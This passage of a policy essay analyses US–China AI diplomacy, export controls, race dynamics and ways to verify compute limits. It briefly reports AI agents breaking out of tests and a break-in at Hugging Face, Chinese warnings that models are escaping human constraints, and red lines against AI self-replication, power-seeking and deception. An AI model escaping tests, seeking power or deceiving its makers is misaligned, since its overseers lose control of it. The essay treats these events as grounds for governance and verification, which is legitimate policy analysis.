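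Export controls also weaken trust in any later agreement. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling the chips it runs on. Most schemes for checking compliance with an AI agreement rely on the same idea, so a Chinese official could reasonably expect any figures given to inspectors to be used in designing the next round of controls.

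### China and the nuclear test bans

China has faced a choice like this before. In June 1959 the Soviet Union broke a promise to give China a sample atomic bomb, citing its test-ban talks with the United States and Britain. Chinese engineers carried on alone and named their first device 596, after the year and month of the refusal.

On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It still allowed tests underground, where testing is slower and more expensive for a newcomer. The United States had already carried out around 300 tests, and China had carried out none. China called the treaty a fraud that protected the three powers' monopoly. It proposed destroying all nuclear weapons instead, at a time when it had none to give up. On 16 October 1964 it exploded its first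 bomb in the atmosphere, at Lop Nur in Xinjiang.

All the reasons for refusal applied in 1963. The treaty would have stopped China just short of the nuclear capability the others had, the countries proposing it already had that capability, and one of them had recently broken a promise. Any fear Chinese leaders had of nuclear war or fallout did not outweigh these reasons.

Thirty-three years later China accepted a much stricter rule. It carried out its last test on 29 July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, on 24 September, the day it opened for signature. China was still far behind, having conducted 45 tests while the United States had conducted more than 1,000. But it had a small arsenal it could use to retaliate after an attack, and it had finished testing newer warhead designs before the deadline. A country that is behind may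 therefore accept joint limits if it already has the capability it needs.

Other causes could explain why China accepted a nuclear test ban in 1996. By then the other nuclear powers had all stopped testing, and China wanted a better reputation abroad. Signing the treaty also committed China to less than it seemed, since neither China nor the United States went on to ratify it. China's record alone can't separate these explanations from the possibility that it signed because it already had sufficient nuclear capability.

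A few dozen nuclear warheads that survive an attack deter even a much larger power, but it is harder to say how much AI capability would be enough. If Lu Chuanying and Di Dongsheng are right that using AI matters more than being at the frontier, China may already be close to having enough, and a ceiling would do it little harm. But if a lead compounds once AI does the research, even a small lag is unsafe, and China would never reach a point where it could comfortably sign.

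The 1963 test ban treaty also mainly restricted tests that newcomers needed, whereas a ceiling on frontier models would stop the leader first. China's refusal to sign it is therefore good evidence of how China would respond to a licensing threshold that locked in the incumbents, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to a ceiling.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects caution. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

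A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's hostility to the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would then also be its chance of success and its payoff. If the follower holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower gets s(1 − e). Holding back is at least as good when

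s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader wants its project to succeed, so it takes as much care as it can without tempting the follower to try to overtake it. Its level of caution therefore equals its lead divided by the follower's hostility, up to a maximum of 1.

With hostility of 0.6 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. The follower could overtake by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. It gets the same payoff by holding back, because the leader then has a 0.5 chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.4 to the follower. If the lead grows to 0.6, the leader's safety level reaches 1 and the risk disappears.

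| Lead | Follower's hostility | Leader's caution | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 56% |

Halving the follower's hostility reduces the danger as much as doubling the lead. The lead is a third larger in the last row than in the first, but hostility is 50% higher, so the race is more dangerous. Chip controls make the race safer in this model only if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase Chinese hostility.

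Under the formula, the follower also has a reason to want limits. With a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 0.6, its expected payoff is 0.2, and an agreement that made the leader completely careful would double that to 0.4. But a government with hostility of 1, which regards an American victory as no better than a catastrophe, would get nothing either way, so this reason would not apply to it.

More information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with hostility of 0.6 and a maximum capability of 1, the paper's formulas give an average risk of disaster of 17% if neither team knows either team's capability, 48% if both teams know both capabilities, and 58% if each team knows only its own. So disclosure without an agreement to slow down could do harm.

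Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out uncertain information about rivals, differences in hostility between teams, and any change over time. Other omissions also matter for China. In the model a team's capability is fixed, so a follower cannot copy the leader, and the leader cannot use its AI to pull further ahead. Teams cannot sabotage rivals or withhold chips from them. A given level of safety always slows a team by the same amount, although shared research could reduce the slowdown. Nobody has measured hostility or safety on the model's scales, so the formula can show the direction of a change's effect but not its size.

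### The American proposals to pace AI

The current version of this dispute began in September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wrote that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He called for slowing progress without halting training, first by placing independent evaluators inside each company, then through coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally through coordination with authoritarian governments.

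According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese ones, because a Chinese lead would let Beijing dominate the democracies militarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) therefore wants Washington to seek safety coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He also supports three bills on chip restrictions, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

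Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. In December the public American lead was about three months. Anthropic estimates that closing the gaps in export controls and stopping distillation could lengthen it to 12 to 24 months. That is about as much time as Amodei wants, and about the lead that a tenfold compute advantage would give if the follower could copy nothing. Anthropic also argues that a close race would push firms on both sides to release models without proper checks and make governments reluctant to regulate.

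*Racing to the Precipice* supports the claim about close races, because in its model the leader's caution shrinks to nothing as its lead does. But the lead that matters in the model is over the next-best team, whatever its country, and in AI that team is usually American. Holding China two years back would not make Anthropic or OpenAI more careful if they were still weeks apart from each other. American companies would therefore have to coordinate first for the lead over China to make them more cautious. That coordination is uncertain, and Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the companies have not agreed on what to measure, that antitrust law may get in the way, and that almost as much risk would remain if one major developer refused.

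The plan looks even worse from Beijing. It would slow Chinese companies to give American ones time to be careful, and nothing would require the Americans to use the time that way.

Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. If the longer wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges. If they are roughly right, the longer wait would use up most or all of a three-month lead, so under Amodei's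 rule the United States could not slow down much more without China.

Lifland doubts that one or two years would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so requires an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China kept racing, he would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

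In the racing formula, a unilateral pause shortens the lead, which reduces caution unless the pause lowers Chinese hostility by a larger proportion or produces a binding agreement. Controls lengthen the lead, which increases caution unless they raise hostility by a larger proportion. Nobody has measured how Chinese hostility responds to either. The Center for American Progress reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September "because the Chinese won't pause". Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive interviewed in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, calls that belief one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries, but the United States has never tested it by slowing down.

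Amodei has moved slightly towards a conditional pause. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 7 December 2026) reported that he would support one as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026) added that he doubted such an agreement would last and preferred chip controls and limits on distillation. From China's side, the controls, which hurt it in any case, are the more practical option, and the freeze, which would treat both countries equally, is unlikely.

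In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding objects that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation on safety. He also doubts that a large American lead makes the outcome safer, and quotes *Racing to the Precipice* in support. The passage he quotes is about adding more teams when each knows only its own capability, so it has little bearing on the size of a lead. When capabilities are public, the paper supports Anthropic's view that a large lead is safer. Ding's objection about cooperation is stronger, and so is his point that new technologies have taken decades to change armies and economies. If AI also takes decades, a two-year lead matters less, and the damage that controls do to relations lasts longer.

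Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which said Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI. The racing model cannot represent this danger because the follower in it can only respond by taking more risks with its own AI.

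The nuclear record also counts against Anthropic's claim that talks go best from a position of great advantage. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. It signed its first agreement limiting long-range missiles in 1972, when it had roughly caught up. A large lead did not persuade China in 1963 either. Leicht and Singer expect Beijing's position to change if Chinese companies begin to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

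### A ceiling on capability

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's second essay. The Next Web reported that they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity as the measure, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

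If this limit applied to Chinese companies too, it would be a ceiling, the kind of limit that should suit a follower best. American companies would reach it first, and Chinese companies could close the gap while the Americans waited. But the gap might reopen, because companies would need adequate safeguards to move past each limit. A laboratory with more compute can do more safety research and testing, so American companies might meet that condition sooner. China would also want to know who judged the safeguards.

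Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game a limit on it, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Distillation is especially useful in reinforcement learning, so a perplexity limit could leave Chinese laboratories free to use their main shortcut. That is another reason for them to favour the limit and for the US government to oppose it.

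### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) propose a way to restrain the leader without a treaty. They expect any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence to face sabotage by its rivals. The rivals could begin with spying, go on to cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and as a last resort attack data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already roughly describes relations between the great powers.

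Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project appeals to a country with few chips, because wrecking a training run takes far less compute than matching it. The threat would also give the leader a reason to negotiate. But the follower has to see the dangerous project in time, which is harder than spotting a nuclear plant, a single site with a recognisable purpose. AI research is spread over many data centres that also serve customers, and the decisive step might be an algorithm. The leader may also have the best AI for defending its networks, and sabotage might only delay the project and could still start a war.

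In 1963 and 1964 the roles were reversed, and American officials considered attacking or sabotaging China's nuclear plants. President Kennedy had an envoy sound out Moscow, which showed no interest, and President Johnson's advisers decided against acting alone a month before the first Chinese test. The strongest country in the world didn't carry out this kind of threat against a poor and isolated rival, so China might well hesitate to carry one out against the United States. Bauschard's closing window and the deterrent described by Hendrycks and his colleagues are nearly the same prediction. They differ mostly over whether the leader would back down.

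### How inspectors could check a limit

Countries that distrust each other need a way to verify any agreement they make, and compute is the easiest AI input to monitor. Ideas and data can cross a border unseen, but chips are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. The 30,000 H100s that could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in three months draw about 42 megawatts, and satellites can detect the power lines and cooling equipment that such a site needs.

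Inspectors who count a country's chips can estimate how much it could train, but not what it has trained. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggested having each chip save occasional snapshots of the model it is working on. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors could check that record by sampling some chips and repeating small parts of the computation.

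Limits on training become harder to check as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A run of 10^25 operations needs about 3,000 H100s for three months, and these draw roughly 4 megawatts, which is easy to hide in an ordinary data centre. Limits on research are even harder to check, because inspectors would have to know what share of a company's chips was running experiments rather than serving customers. Leicht and Singer describe the science of verification as nascent, and they don't yet know which tools would be technically possible.

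Amodei's answer for American companies is evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. China would have to let foreigners, or an international body, into laboratories such as DeepSeek's and ByteDance's. It would probably have to disclose

- how many advanced chips it has and where they are, including smuggled ones and any in military or state data centres;
- how many chips Huawei makes, which outsiders can only estimate;
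- the compute that its companies rent abroad;
- training records detailed enough to reveal some of its laboratories' methods.

Much of this would help the United States enforce its controls. An accurate inventory would show which smuggling routes work, and would put in writing what Liang told his investors about "noncompliant chips". American companies would also have to reveal their unreleased models, but no foreign government is trying to cut off their supply of chips. China could reasonably ask for an amnesty on chips already in the country, or a promise to relax some controls, before it disclosed what it has.

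The nuclear test ban treaty suggests how hard that bargain would be. Seismic stations abroad can detect an underground explosion without anyone entering the country, but in 1996 China still fought to make on-site inspections difficult to order. The final treaty required 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to approve each one. A training run can't be detected from abroad this way, so an AI agreement would need more of the on-site access that China resisted.

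Ding's warning about controls applies most directly to verifying an agreement. Most of China's AI compute still comes from American-designed chips, and their makers could in principle build verification checks into future chips. Beijing already distrusts the idea. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, after American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips report their location. The more the controls push Chinese laboratories towards Huawei, the less of their compute American companies could equip with such checks, and the more any agreement will depend on what Beijing chooses to reveal.

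## What China has proposed and agreed to on shared AI risks

If a shortage of chips makes a country more eager for joint limits on AI, China's official statements since 2022 should include requests for them. A country that is behind would most obviously ask for a cap on the most capable models. Since 2023, Chinese leaders have called for measures including human control of AI, safety tests, a larger role for the United Nations and an end to American restrictions, but none of their main proposals includes such a cap.

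### Official positions from 2021 to 2024

Chinese diplomats asked for rules on AI before the compute shortage began. In December 2021, ten months before the first broad chip controls, they submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN conference on conventional weapons. They asked states to keep weapons under human control, to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner and not to use it to seek absolute military advantage.

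Xi Jinping announced a wider programme, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023. Under it, countries would sort AI systems by risk, test them and ensure that AI always remained under human control. The Chinese government also opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which plainly meant the chip controls. BIS had announced its second round of controls the day before, but the timing was probably a coincidence, because governments rarely write such documents overnight and Xi was speaking at a long-planned forum on China's overseas infrastructure programme.

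Two weeks later China joined the United States and more than two dozen other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Later that November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to China, its delegation wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and objected sternly to American restrictions. The White House said its officials had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

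A week before the Geneva talks, Washington revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell laptop and phone chips to Huawei. Chinese officials complained about export controls but still attended.

The most specific promise of this period came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner, which was China's wording from 2021. The promise restricts one use of AI but doesn't limit its abilities. Both governments gave up little by making it, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its nuclear weapons.

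In Lima, Xi criticised the American "small yard, high fence" approach of strict controls on a few technologies. Washington issued its next large package of chip controls 16 days later, and China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the following day. Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement.

### The action plan of 2025

Li Qiang, China's premier, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 by proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in the city. The government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Under its safety section, countries would assess and grade risks, test AI systems, share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. Much of the rest is about development, including data centres, clean power, open-source software and help for poorer countries.

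Li's speech went further on access, naming the short supply of AI chips and restrictions on talent exchanges as bottlenecks and warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. This is the clearest request for technology among China's major statements on AI governance. It came less than two weeks after Washington promised to license the H20, so Chinese access to American chips was improving at the time.

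The proposed organisation would promote innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries and coordinate rules. Most of its likely members want more AI sooner, so it is an unlikely place to negotiate a slowdown. It would suit a country that hopes to supply the world with cheap models.

By the end of that year, AI had become an ordinary topic in talks with Washington. When Xi met President Trump in South Korea on 30 October, he listed AI among areas for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

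### Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the next meeting, in Beijing on 14 May 2026, did not mention AI. In that account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi named trade, health, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement as fields for more cooperation. Five days later, in answer to a question at a press briefing, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

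Scholars at Fudan University's AI governance centre had set a higher standard for the summit than an agreement to talk, which is still procedural. In *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), they asked whether the governments could get from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management.

*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, interprets Xi's language about "strategic stability" as an attempt to prolong the trade truce, gain time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. One contributor to DigiChina's expert forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* wrote that Washington had relaxed controls on the H200 and on mid-range chips, while Beijing had suspended its export controls on rare earths until November. The AI dialogue therefore came while both governments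 were easing technology restrictions, although neither publicly linked it to those concessions.

In September, Chinese and American teams discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The same consultations extended the trade truce, so they were a good setting for a government that wanted to offer AI safety measures in return for chips.

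Xi visited the White House on 24 September. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" in AI. That was the closest he came to raising export controls in connection with AI. He also proposed more dialogue, joint efforts to prevent misuse, and human control of AI.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists two results of the visit that concern AI. The governments agreed to establish a China-U.S. AI Dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. They also agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The list includes nothing on chips or on limits to AI development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new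 working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

Trump had ruled out anything stronger two days before the talks, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on the morning of the talks he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". He was partly right, because Xi had not asked for a slowdown. But China wants international rules centred on the UN. Guo Jiakun repeated this on 28 September and offered to continue the dialogue with Washington, according to Xinhua's Japanese service.

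### Shenzhen, November 2026

Details of the dialogue emerged slowly. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning suggested asking the department responsible, according to 华尔街见闻. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that a month later, in a speech in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

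Those details matter because an alert gives away information about the sender. If a Chinese laboratory's agents broke out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July, Washington would learn from the report roughly how capable the agents were and how weak the laboratory's safeguards had been. A government that expected this information to reach the people who write export controls would want a high threshold for alerts.

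Beijing had two reasons for anger in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. One was an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. When reporters asked about it on 16 November, Mao replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles, according to China News Service (2026). The other was the remote-access rule, which the Commerce Department announced the same day and which took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met.

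Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that he called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. He did not mention chips, although he asked in general terms that the two sides address each other's concerns on trade. Xinhua's fuller Chinese account adds that Trump proposed cooperation on farm products, energy and "superintelligence", whereas Xi used the usual Chinese word for artificial intelligence. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

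The only new commitment is one Bessent announced on 20 November, when he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That would be much broader than the nuclear promise of 2024, but in the same remarks he narrowed it to "major military actions", without saying what counts as major. Neither of Xinhua's accounts includes the agreement. Chinese diplomats have favoured human control of weapons since 2021, so Xi may well have said something like it, but it is hard to hold China to a promise that only the United States has announced.

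Xinhua's accounts also leave unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Access, limits and conditions

The table sets China's requests beside the nearest American decision on Chinese access to technology.

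| Date | Occasion | Requests on AI risks | Requests on access | Nearest American decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Human control, testing, grading by risk | End "coercive measures" | Tighter chip controls the day before |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva talks | Global rules through the UN | End American restrictions | Huawei supply licences revoked a week before |
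| 16 November 2024 | Lima meeting | Human control of nuclear decisions | End "small yard, high fence" | Tighter chip controls 16 days after |
| 26 July 2025 | Action plan | Testing, threat sharing, emergency plans | More chips, fewer barriers | H20 licences promised less than two weeks before |
| 14 May 2026 | Beijing meeting | A dialogue | None published | H200 sales approved for ten companies that month |
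| 24 September 2026 | Washington meeting | Dialogue, preventing misuse, human control | "Not guard against each other" | Distillation accusation 16 days before |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting | Coordination on safety risks, human control | No direct mention of chips | Remote-access rule the same day |

China usually asked for both safety measures and access, but it never publicly made one a condition of the other. The joint risk reduction measures it requested were mild, since a country can keep AI under human control, test it and report accidents while building ever stronger models.

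Beijing has made security talks conditional on other issues before. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control consultations with Washington because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It could have suspended the AI dialogue too after the remote-access rule. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, but two days later Xi asked for more coordination on AI. He may value the dialogue itself, or he may have been protecting the wider truce. The dialogue may also be too modest to give Beijing much leverage.

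It is harder to explain why China has not proposed a ceiling. Trump would almost certainly have rejected one, so Beijing could have proposed it at little risk and gained credit with other governments, much as it proposed total nuclear disarmament in 1963, when it had no bomb. But any serious proposal would raise questions about inspection, and China would have to disclose its chips. Chinese officials also tell developing countries that they have a right to the benefits of AI, and a ceiling would be hard to reconcile with that message. Or they may not think frontier AI is dangerous enough yet to justify one.

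### The Qiushi essay and the American proposals

That last explanation weakened in November 2026. An essay in the Party journal Qiushi, titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

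Sheehan's reading focuses on the warning's appearance in Qiushi. The venue matters because the idea was not new to official China. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI safety framework that did not rule out AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from humans. Few people outside the field read standards documents, whereas Party officials across China read Qiushi, and an editor there would not run such a claim carelessly.

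Even so, the essay is not policy, and Qiushi also published Yu Xiaohui's optimistic article about how quickly Chinese models catch up. The essay matters more because it challenges the Chinese argument that coming first makes little difference, which assumes gradual progress. If the Party took an intelligence explosion seriously, it would have to worry about which country's laboratory set it off, and it would have a much stronger reason to want a ceiling.

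Chinese replies to the American proposals for a slower pace have been brief. The foreign ministry dismissed Dario Amodei's plan as "fearmongering", yet the Qiushi essay described much the same danger. These positions are easier to reconcile if Beijing objected mainly to the terms. As Rhodium Group summarises it, the argument for pacing also calls for the strictest possible controls on China, which a Chinese official could reject while accepting the premise about danger.

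None of the official texts from September to November contains a counter-offer to Amodei's plan or to OpenAI's later proposal for limits on capability, which appeared eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting. The closest China's top leadership came to a reply was Xi's remark that the two countries should not "guard against each other."

### Chinese scientists and companies

Some Chinese scientists have endorsed much firmer limits than their government has. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers since October 2023. The Chinese participants include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University; Zhang Yaqin, also of Tsinghua; and Xue Lan, who chairs an expert committee that advises the government on AI governance.

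At the meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines for AI systems, which should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help, seek power, deceive their makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. The first red line would forbid full recursive self-improvement. The participants also wanted governments to register models and training runs above set levels of compute or capability, and they did not ask for chips in return.

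Later meetings dealt with enforcement. In Venice in September 2024, the group called for international agreements on emergency preparedness and for research on ways to verify compliance. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group, which included Chinese scientists, asked the major powers to set specific, verifiable red lines. Premier Li Qiang asked for access in his speech on chips and cooperation in the same city that week.

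That October, Yao and Zhang also signed an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public supports it. Zhang still says that China needs more computing power, which he evidently considers compatible with limiting what anyone builds with it.

These scientists do not represent Chinese opinion as a whole, because the organisers invited people who already worried about the dangers. Most of them no longer run the laboratories that would have to obey the limits. But they are not outsiders. In June 2024, a few months after Yao endorsed the red lines, Xi exchanged letters with him and praised his work.

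Chinese companies have promised less. Zhipu was among the first 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. Signatories promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. This limits them on paper, but each company sets its own threshold. In 2025, the American evaluation group METR counted twelve published safety policies of this kind, none from a Chinese company.

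In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of commitments drawn up by an industry alliance linked to Yu Xiaohui's academy. They promised to set up safety teams, have people attack their models to find weaknesses, protect data and publish information about what their models can do. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment found the promises similar to those of Western companies. The Chinese commitments set no level of risk at which a company must stop.

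According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang Wenfeng's four-hour meeting with investors, which is awkward given DeepSeek's signature. Investors chose most of the subjects, including Huawei's chips, but Liang could have raised the risks himself when he spoke at length about models that would learn continually and build their successors. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that those behind in the race have an interest in hoping it is far from over, and that Liang may also worry less than others about where it leads.

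### Why 2026 brought more agreement

China and the United States agreed on more AI talks and channels in 2026 than in the previous two years, and the Qiushi essay used new language. The chip gap is a poor explanation for these changes, because it had already existed for more than three years. Xi's main request in Shenzhen, that AI always remain under human control, repeats the Chinese text of 2023 word for word, and the request for human control of weapons is older than the broad export controls. If scarcity had made Beijing keener on joint limits, its requests should have become more demanding as controls tightened, but they stayed much the same.

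Scarcity is more evident in China's requests for access to technology. Li Qiang cited the chip shortage in 2025, and Beijing's complaints about coercive measures and exclusive circles are a response to American policy. So far, the controls seem to have given Beijing more reason to ask for technology without leading it to ask for a slowdown in AI development.

Diplomacy best explains the U.S.–China dialogue on AI. The first AI talks followed a friendly meeting between Biden and Xi, and the idea returned in May 2026 after six months of truce, when Washington was loosening the H200 controls. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) also credits the Xi–Trump meeting with making the handling of AI issues more pragmatic. If pressure from export controls had led China to agree to talks, the agreement should have come after the controls were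 tightened.

The software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found in the spring of 2026 may also have helped, because they gave both governments something concrete to discuss in Beijing. The break-in at Hugging Face came in July, after the governments had agreed to talk, but it may explain why they added a channel for incidents in September. It would also fit the Qiushi essay's remark about models escaping human constraints.

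Matching dates like this can prove very little. The table has only seven meetings and documents, and officials drafted most of the texts weeks or months before their dates. Washington also times its controls around meetings with Xi, sometimes holding them back and, in November, publishing one just beforehand. The same diplomacy may therefore explain both a month without new controls and the friendly Chinese statement that follows it. Nobody can observe how China would have behaved without the controls, and published accounts leave out whatever Chinese negotiators asked for in private.
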